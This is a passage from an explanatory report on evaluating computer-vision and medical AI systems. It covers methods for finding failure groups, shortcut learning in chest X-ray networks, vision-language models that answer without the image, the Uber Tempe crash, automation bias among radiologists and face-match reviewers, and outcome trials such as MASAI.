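Raising the setting γ gives more weight to grouping images by the kind of error and less to grouping them by appearance. Here a good group would contain empty skies that the detector labelled "bird".

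To describe a group in words, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one (perhaps "sky") whose embedding best matches the difference.

To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with a known weak group. In some, the group was rare in the training data. In others, many of its labels were wrong, or a misleading cue was correlated with the right answer, as drains are with collapsed lungs. Domino recovered 36% of the known groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It named the group exactly in 35% of cases.

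Domino missed almost two thirds of the failures its developers had planted. On natural images with misleading cues, it did worse than a simple method that sorts images into true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Domino's developers, Eyuboglu and colleagues, warn that such tools could give a false sense of security.

Later evaluations show some progress. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares four methods on 886 public test cases, and its method outperforms Domino, which usually comes second. But these cases use photographs of celebrities and everyday objects, so the ranking may not hold for medical scans. The usual score is based only on the ten images that fit a group best, so it can miss unrelated images in the rest of the group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds a measure of how much of the whole group belongs to the known failure.

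Real systems have no known list of failures to check these methods against, and *HiBug2* (2025) points out that the field has no standard way to evaluate them. It also found that repairing one group of errors improved performance on overlapping groups, so a list of ten groups may have only two or three causes.

Methods that group images by the tested network's own internal features can easily miss errors caused by how an image was acquired. Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences between scanners. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that the network's features may therefore no longer contain the difference that caused the errors. Domino's results fit this argument. On natural images, embeddings from a separate network recovered known groups much better than the tested network's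 own features did, although the gap was far smaller when the failure came from a misleading cue. An evaluator should therefore also sort errors by scanner, site and date, and have a specialist look through them.

### Confirming a group on fresh data

A vendor could fairly object that an unlimited search is bound to turn up chance differences, which are already a risk with a dozen comparisons between demographic groups. Suppose a system gets 5% of images wrong, entirely at random, and an evaluator examines 1,000 groups of 20 images each. On average, about 16 of the groups will contain at least four errors, an error rate of 20% or more, by chance alone.

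The search only suggests possible weaknesses, so evaluators need to test them on images that played no part in it. They write a definition of each group that someone else could apply, such as "collapsed lung with no drain visible", then collect new images that fit it and count the errors. If the group's high error rate was a fluke, it should fall back to about 5%, or five errors in 100 new images. If the true rate is 20%, there should be about 20 errors. Twelve or more would be strong evidence of a real weakness, since a system with a 5% error rate would make that many less than 1% of the time.

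The sample has to be large enough to support a conclusion. *HiBug2* used only 20 held-out images to check one of its repairs. For a very rare condition, a hospital may need years to collect 100 new cases. In the meantime, the evaluator can investigate the suspected cause directly.

### Changing one thing at a time

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, show how to find the ways a system fails. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, coincided perfectly with the disease.

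DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and many negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks showed a similar drop. The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differing definitions of "positive" did not explain it.

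To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained other networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, but often added or removed markers too.

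A saliency map only suggests a cause, so the researchers tested that cause by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. To check whether pasting anything into the picture would have the same effect, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect.

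They also found that external validation can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both collections. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both, a network could use sex as a clue and still score well at the new hospital. Finding out why it did well would take an experiment on the images.

### Medical answers without the medical image

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can also rely on shortcuts in the question. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested such models on images of surgery. Small changes to the question, such as replacing an instrument's name with "tool", caused large drops in accuracy even though the image and the correct answer stayed the same.

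Removing the images, as in *MIRAGE*, affects models differently. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), small open models scored 7 to 20 percentage points lower on medical questions without the images, so the images did contribute. Three of the models still scored 32% to 37% without them, above the 25% expected from guessing. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) instead replaced the images with a blank placeholder, using 60 Italian medical exam questions that require the image.

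A model may behave differently when it has no image at all, so in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept the question and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. A correct answer should change if the new X-ray has the opposite finding and stay the same if the finding is the same.

The study tested eight open systems, two of which received only text. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" whatever the image. Four systems did use the image, but for about half of the questions they had answered correctly, they gave the same answer when shown an X-ray with the opposite finding. One of the text-only models scored 55.3% overall, higher than two models that had the images. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Two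 radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Swapping the whole X-ray changes far more than the finding. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, instead used software to replace the abnormality, such as a polyp or tumour, with plausible tissue. They also made a control image with an edit of the same shape elsewhere, leaving the abnormality in place. A model that uses the evidence should change its answer for the erased image and keep it for the control.

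Nine current commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images that showed an abnormality. They also reported the abnormality on 41% to 62% of the images from which the researchers had erased it. None reported a finding on a blank grey image, so a blank-image test would have missed the problem.

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist checked 36 of the erasures and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted, the models reported the finding 43% of the time. The sample is small (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), but leftover traces of the abnormality don't explain all of these reports. Surrounding tissue or a visible instrument may also suggest a finding.

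Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased abnormalities and was right on 85% of the images that showed one. On datasets that were new to it, it still reported few erased abnormalities, but it was right on only 48% of the images that showed one, compared with 74% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, with and without a polyp, it was no better than the model they had started from. A repair can succeed on the test that prompted it and do little for ordinary images, so repairs need fresh tests, just as suspected failures do.

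### Right answers, wrong places

Some models also mark where things are in an image, and other software may act on those marks. Mohinta and Cardona (2026), in *Spatial Action Review*, examined this using electron microscope images of cells. They asked a model a multiple-choice question about mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and separately asked it to put a point on each one. They counted a "silent failure" when the model answered correctly but its points hit fewer than half of the mitochondria.

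The table compares three versions of the model on the same 753 image regions. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Version | Correct answers | Silent failures, as a share of all regions | Silent failures, as a share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 43.7% | 33.6% | 77% |
| Trained on answers | 50.6% | 38.1% | 75% |
| Trained on answers, then on points | 50.6% | 29.7% | 59% |

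Training the model on answers made its answers more accurate, but it also made silent failures more common. The model's pointing did not get worse, but it now gave more correct answers, and about three quarters of them still came with bad points. A scientist who checks only the answers would therefore accept more bad points.

The two versions with 50.6% accuracy would tie on a benchmark that scores only answers, although one has far fewer silent failures. Mohinta and Cardona also broke down the results of another version by question type and dataset. When a combination has fewer than 20 records, they advise looking at the examples, because the rate itself is unreliable.

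### Scoring failure modes by severity, frequency and detectability

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which failures to deal with first. A team lists each failure with its cause and effect, then scores it from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to notice before it does harm. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores and starts with the failure that has the highest product.

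Here is an example for a system that moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of a radiologist's queue. The scores are invented.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Hard to notice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a collapsed lung without a drain | The network relies on drains | An untreated patient waits, and could die | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |
| Marks a lung with a drain as urgent | The training labels don't separate treated from untreated lungs | Other patients wait slightly longer | 4 | 9 | 6 | 216 |
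| Mistakes a fold of skin for a collapsed lung | The fold looks like the edge of a lung | The radiologist reads a healthy X-ray first | 2 | 7 | 2 | 28 |
| Stops working | A server fails | The radiologist reads X-rays in order of arrival | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The table helps the team think about causes and consequences. For example, alerts about treated lungs are hard to recognise as a problem because each one is technically correct. But ranking the failures by the product of their scores places a slight delay above a possible death.

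The scores only put things in order, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity of 10 counts as two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4, though a death is far worse than that relative to a slight delay. Frequency scores of 9 and 3 might stand for one case in ten and one in a thousand, a hundredfold difference that the product treats as threefold. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the team had given the slight delay a severity of 3, its product would have been 162 and the order would have reversed.

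A safer method is to consider severity first. The team requires a safeguard for any failure that could kill someone, even if the product of its severity, frequency and detectability scores is low, and uses frequency and detectability to rank failures of similar severity. The car industry moved in this direction in 2019, when a joint American and German handbook replaced the product with a priority table that gives the most weight to severity.

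Estimated counts are better than scores where the data exist. If a hospital sees 50 patients a year with a collapsed lung and no chest drain, and the system misses 40% of them, 20 patients a year will wait in the ordinary queue. The hospital could refuse to use the system until its sensitivity for these patients reaches an agreed level on fresh cases. It could also limit how long any X-ray may wait, which would reduce the harm from misses of every kind.

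### The crash in Tempe

Some failures come from the way parts of a system work together. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

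| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
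| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its past positions, but whenever the object's classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. As a result, it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

Other design assumptions made this worse. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. It did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

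The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It would not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

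An earlier prediction would have left the car plenty of room to stop. Within the software's braking limits, it needed about 40 metres. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before.

Uber was relying on the person in the driver's seat to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of several contributing factors. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking when Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

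Scoring individual images would not have revealed this failure. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so a test that counted detected objects would have recorded a success. A test of classifications would have recorded some errors, but not that the system discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it changed her label. A camera test would also have examined the wrong sensors, because the classifications in the timeline came from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. She was visible in the forward camera's video for only about the last two seconds.

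An evaluator could have found the fault by replaying a recording of someone crossing a road and changing only the person's label from moment to moment. Any change in the predicted path would then have shown that relabeling was the cause. The situation was also foreseeable, because Uber's test drivers had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But the engineers knew the details of that crash when they made the changes, so the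 changes still needed testing on crossings that hadn't been used to design them.

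## Testing the system together with its users

Most vision systems in medicine and policing depend on a person to catch their mistakes, as Uber's did. A radiologist can dismiss a mark on a mammogram, and an officer can reject a suggested face. Evaluators therefore need to measure how well the person and the system perform together, which can be better or worse than either alone.

### Why the two accuracies can't simply be combined

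Suppose a system finds 90% of cancers and a radiologist working alone finds 80%. If they miss different cancers, the two together could find all of them. If the radiologist also misses every cancer the system misses, the most they can find is 90%. The result also depends on which outputs the radiologist accepts. Let *s* be the system's sensitivity, *a* the share of the cancers it flags that the radiologist recalls, and *c* the share of the cancers it misses that the radiologist catches. Then

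joint sensitivity = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*c*

The table shows three radiologists, each of whom would find 80% of cancers alone, using the same system:

| Radiologist | *a* | *c* | Joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the output well | 98% | 60% | 94.2% |
| Accepts almost everything | 100% | 10% | 91.0% |
| Distrusts the system | 85% | 60% | 82.5% |

The second radiologist shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. She still finds more cancers than she would alone, but she also recalls every healthy woman the system flags. An evaluator has to do the same calculation for healthy women to see whether detecting the extra cancers justifies the extra recalls.

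Of these numbers, *c* is the hardest to measure because good systems make few mistakes. Among 100 cancers, this system misses only ten. If a radiologist catches six of those, the true value of *c* could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

### Four test designs

| Design | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Some readers use the system and others don't | The average effect of assistance | Small effects, because readers differ so much from one another |
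| Crossover: every reader reads every case both with and without the system | The effect on each reader, with the same cases | Behaviour in ordinary work, where disease is rarer and mistakes have consequences |
| Planted wrong outputs | How often users catch the system's errors | How often such errors occur in practice |
| Logs of overrides | How often users depart from the output in real work | Whether they were right to do so |

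In a crossover study, half the readers start with the system and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. A gap of several weeks between the two readings gives them time to forget the cases. A faster method is to record each reader's answer, show the system's output, and let the reader revise. This reveals every change of mind, but people who have already committed to an answer may defer to the system less than they would at work.

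Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2025) asked 12 radiologists to read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. AI support raised average sensitivity from 81.7% to 87.2%, with no significant change in specificity or reading time. Eye tracking showed that with support the radiologists looked at less of the breast but spent longer on the areas that contained cancer. This saves effort if the system marks the right areas, but could be risky if it misses a cancer elsewhere.

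Override logs are easy to collect but easy to misread, because they don't record whether each override was correct. Suppose two hospitals each use a system on 1,000 scans. The system is wrong on 50 scans at each hospital, and staff override it 30 times. At the first hospital, 25 overrides correct an error and five introduce one, which leaves 30 errors. At the second, five overrides correct an error and 25 introduce one, which leaves 70 errors, more than if staff had accepted every output. Both hospitals have an override rate of 3%, so to tell them apart, an evaluator has to find out whether disease was present in the overridden scans and in a sample of the others.

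### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) planted errors to measure automation bias in mammography. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

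| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But this comparison doesn't show how many they would have misrated without any suggestion.

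The planted errors were also far more common than a hospital would accept. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced group would get about 71% of ratings right. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists reacted the same way, they would get 0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5%, or about 80%. But they might react differently, since people who seldom see a system fail may check it less carefully.

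Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI results, some of them deliberately wrong. When the result wrongly indicated that an X-ray was normal, the radiologists missed many more abnormalities than without AI. They missed fewer if the researchers told them that the AI result would not be kept in the patient's file, or if the display put a box around suspicious areas. A hospital that changes how the software displays or stores its results may therefore need to repeat the test, even if the network is the same.

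In a later experiment, Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates on average, but the researchers also reported a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that an expert abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. AI advice can raise average accuracy while causing errors that the person would not have made alone.

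### Differences between readers

A system can improve average performance without helping every user. Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of AI assistance on 140 radiologists across 15 chest X-ray tasks and 324 patient cases. The effect varied widely, and some radiologists did worse with assistance. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Radiologists who performed worse on their own did not consistently gain more. The AI's errors had a clearer effect, making radiologists less accurate overall.

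A hospital therefore can't safely assume that a system will help its junior staff most, even though inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled in the mammography experiment. It can test its own readers, but some of those with the worst unaided scores on 30 cases will have been unlucky, and their scores will tend to rise at the next reading with or without assistance. To avoid mistaking this rise for a benefit of the system, the hospital can use one set of cases to identify weak readers and another to measure their gain.

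Some users trust the system too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. The radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray and were often wrong together. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

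### Whether skills fade

A user who comes to depend on a system may do worse when it is unavailable. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, measuring the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

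| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

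But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The last row of the table supports this objection. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although in trials, doctors using such systems have usually found them more often. The patients in the later period may also have had fewer adenomas.

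A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided. A hospital that can't run such a study can still schedule regular unaided readings and compare them with readings from before it adopted the system. The unaided readings would at least show whether staff could cope with a server failure.

### Do trained reviewers catch false matches?

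Police leaders often cite human review as the safeguard against wrong face matches. The National Physical Laboratory found that false positives from Cognitec's face-matching software differed greatly between ethnic groups. The government's later summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, said the police were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public.

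In Britain, people check the results of a retrospective search in two stages. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, an operator verifies a match from the software's list and passes it to the investigating officers, who are then supposed to look for other evidence. The first check depends on how well people compare unfamiliar faces, which psychologists have measured in several experiments.

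Checking a list of candidate faces is hard because the software has already picked the closest lookalikes from a large database. David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from software that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and trained passport officers who used such software every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. Practice alone was evidently not enough, so a police force that wants to rely on its reviewers has to test them.

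The software's answer also influences the reviewer. John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled with an earlier decision that the faces matched or did not. The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before a volunteer called them a match, much as changing a threshold does for software. They did not change how well volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones. A reviewer who starts from a "possible match" may therefore accept a face they would otherwise reject.

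Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock (2023) found that a simulated face recognition system that was nearly always right made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the system alone. Participants failed to correct many of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers. The Federation of American Scientists similarly says that the software police use is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult images, where a person may be unable to correct it.

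People and software do better when they judge separately. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked 57 forensic facial examiners to compare 20 difficult pairs of photographs and gave them months to do it. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. A police force could apply this by having reviewers record a judgement before they see the software's score or ranking, although few reviewers have months for each case.

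These experiments don't measure the error rate of British police operators. A force could measure it by mixing searches with known answers into the operators' ordinary work and counting how many false matches they pass on, withdrawing the planted cases before anyone acts on them. Even if a team rejected all 60 planted false matches in such a test, its true rate of passing them on could still be as high as 5%.

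### What inspectors found in Britain and New York

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, the inspectors found problems at several stages:

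- Users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces in them, which made the results less reliable.
- Some investigators did not know that a result was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further enquiries before acting.
- Some investigators made too few of those enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action.

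Officers also didn't always log their searches, as CaraComp notes, so nobody could later check why someone had become a suspect.

These findings contradict the claim that training and procedures reliably protect the public, but they don't show how often a false match goes undetected. About 216,000 British police searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. If even 1% of those led an officer to pursue the wrong person, that would be more than 2,000 cases a year.

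Ben Russell, the police lead for facial recognition, replied that the police were committed to using it ethically, proportionately and responsibly, and that he was "pleased that HMICFRS has recognised the exciting possibilities of this technology". His published reply gives no figure for how many false matches reviewers catch. Pete Fussey, a former police adviser on the technology, said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet the report describes investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value.

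The UK's data protection regulator had found related weaknesses a few months earlier. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that standards were inconsistent and that forces needed to improve training and make sure staff understood their responsibilities.

New York City's Department of Investigation reported on 17 November 2026 that the police department (NYPD) largely complied with a law on disclosing its surveillance tools, but had weaknesses in its facial recognition procedures. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. NYPD rules require a colleague to review a possible match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) says that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches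 skipped the supervisor's review.

That article puts the number of unsupervised searches at about 8,700, but the figure is doubtful. It is one third of 26,000, which the article gives as the number of searches by a different unit, the Facial Identification Section. The one-third share applies only to the Intelligence Division, so the number of unsupervised searches can't be worked out without that division's own total. A missing approval also doesn't mean that the match was wrong. The finding measures only whether the check took place, but planting false matches would show whether it works.

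### Where the checks failed before wrongful arrests

| Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | An analyst passed on a match from a poor security-camera still. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him from a photo line-up. |
| Christopher Gatlin, Missouri, 2020 | Police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, then arrested him without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail. |
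| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | Police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | One police unit found no match, and another supplied one hours later. He is 6 ft 2 in, and said the suspect was 5 ft 6 in. |
| Jacksonville, Florida, reported in 2026 | Police treated search results as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate. |

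The Federation of American Scientists describes the Gatlin and Woodruff cases. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) identifies the failure in Jacksonville. The sequence of searches for Trevis Williams comes from a letter by the Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers represented him. The second unit belonged to the Intelligence Division. The sequence shows why an evaluator should count repeat searches, because if several teams search for the same face, a false match has to get past only one of them.

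The line-up in Robert Williams's case did not independently confirm the facial recognition match. The software had chosen his photograph because it resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then compared it with the same video. Evidence such as phone location or a receipt could have contradicted the match. Detroit had adopted its first facial recognition policy in 2019, before the arrest. Its rules now prohibit arrests based solely on a match, and in a 2024 settlement with Williams the city agreed not to hold line-ups based only on a facial recognition lead. Detroit police ran nine searches in 2025, and one produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

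Known wrongful arrests can show how checks fail, but not how often. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine in the United States by March 2026. That is almost certainly too low, because the Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven in New York alone over five years, and the Federation's report describes four elsewhere. People who plead guilty or never learn about the search may not appear in any count.

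Better checks would not satisfy every critic. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is accurate. Measuring how well reviewers perform can't settle that argument, but it can test the narrower claim that reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

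### Measuring a driver's attention

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over if it makes a mistake. At 70 mph, a car travels about 63 metres during a two-second glance at a phone. Evaluators measure attention in several ways:

- Sensors in the steering wheel detect the driver's hands. A driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone.
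- A camera inside the car tracks the head and eyes, which gives the share of time spent looking at the road and the number of long glances away. It can't tell whether the driver is thinking about the traffic.
- A driver presses a button whenever a small light or vibration occurs. Slow or missed responses suggest that the driver's mind is busy, but the task itself may keep a bored driver alert.
- On a test track, the evaluator stages a hazard that the car won't handle and records whether and when the driver responds. This is closest to what matters, but a driver can be surprised only once or twice.

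Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene when an automated car needs them to. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes, then placed an obstacle in its path that the car would not avoid. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle. A camera monitoring their gaze would have recorded them as attentive, but they apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

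Drivers also learn how to satisfy a monitoring system. In a 2024 study by IIHS, the insurers' research body, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. As the weeks passed, they responded quickly enough to stop most warnings from escalating, but spent more time on other activities between warnings. An evaluator who counted only the escalated warnings would have concluded that attention was improving, and a one-afternoon test would not have shown the change.

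IIHS also rates the safeguards themselves, including whether a car monitors both the driver's eyes and hands and how quickly its warnings escalate. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it judged 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. These ratings cover what the car does when a driver stops paying attention, but not how often drivers do so or how many hazards they miss, so a manufacturer also needs tests with ordinary drivers.

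### What to report

An evaluation of a person and a system working together should give these quantities, with confidence intervals that allow for differences between people as well as between cases:

| Quantity | Breast screening | Police face search | Partly automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the person alone, the system alone and both together | Sensitivity and specificity on the same mammograms | Correct and false matches on the same searches | Hazards avoided on the same test route |
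| System errors that the person corrects | Missed cancers caught and false alarms dismissed | False matches rejected | Missed hazards to which the driver responds in time |
| Correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides | Flagged cancers not recalled | True matches rejected | Necessary braking that the driver cancels |
| Variation between users | Range across radiologists | Range across reviewers | Range across drivers |
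| Time taken | Minutes per examination | Minutes per search | Seconds to take over |
| Change with long use | Unaided sensitivity before and after months of use | Planted false matches caught, month by month | Long glances away from the road, week by week |
| Required checks that took place | Examinations with the required second reading | Searches with a recorded review and independent evidence | Driving time with working driver monitoring |

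## Measuring effects on patients, road users and the public

A system that helps radiologists find more cancers may still not benefit patients. Some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, and the next screening might have found others while they were still easy to treat. To measure a benefit, an evaluator has to compare people's outcomes with the outcomes they would have had without the system. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so the evaluator needs a comparison group that is as similar as possible but not exposed to the system.

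| Use | Correct output | Outcome that matters | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A flagged cancer | Fewer advanced cancers and deaths | Women randomly assigned to ordinary screening |
| Driverless cars | A detected pedestrian | Fewer injuries and deaths per mile | Human drivers on the same roads |
| Live facial recognition | A correct alert | Less crime, without harm to innocent people | Similar places with the same policing but no cameras |

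### Flagging a cancer and preventing one

Breast screening researchers often count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The count is also hard to improve artificially, because a system can't lower it by flagging harmless growths.

Tests on old mammograms can make a system's likely effect on interval cancers look larger than it is. In the NHS tests, Google's system flagged 25.0% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In a clinic, a radiologist might dismiss some of those marks, and follow-up tests might not find a tumour that was still tiny.

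Many interval cancers are also not visible on the earlier screening mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. Even in hindsight, they saw signs of cancer in only 37 cases (31%).

A software update can improve a system's results on cancers found at screening but not on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

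### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists, so the two groups should have had similar risks of cancer.

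In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The researchers then followed the women for two years.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
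| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

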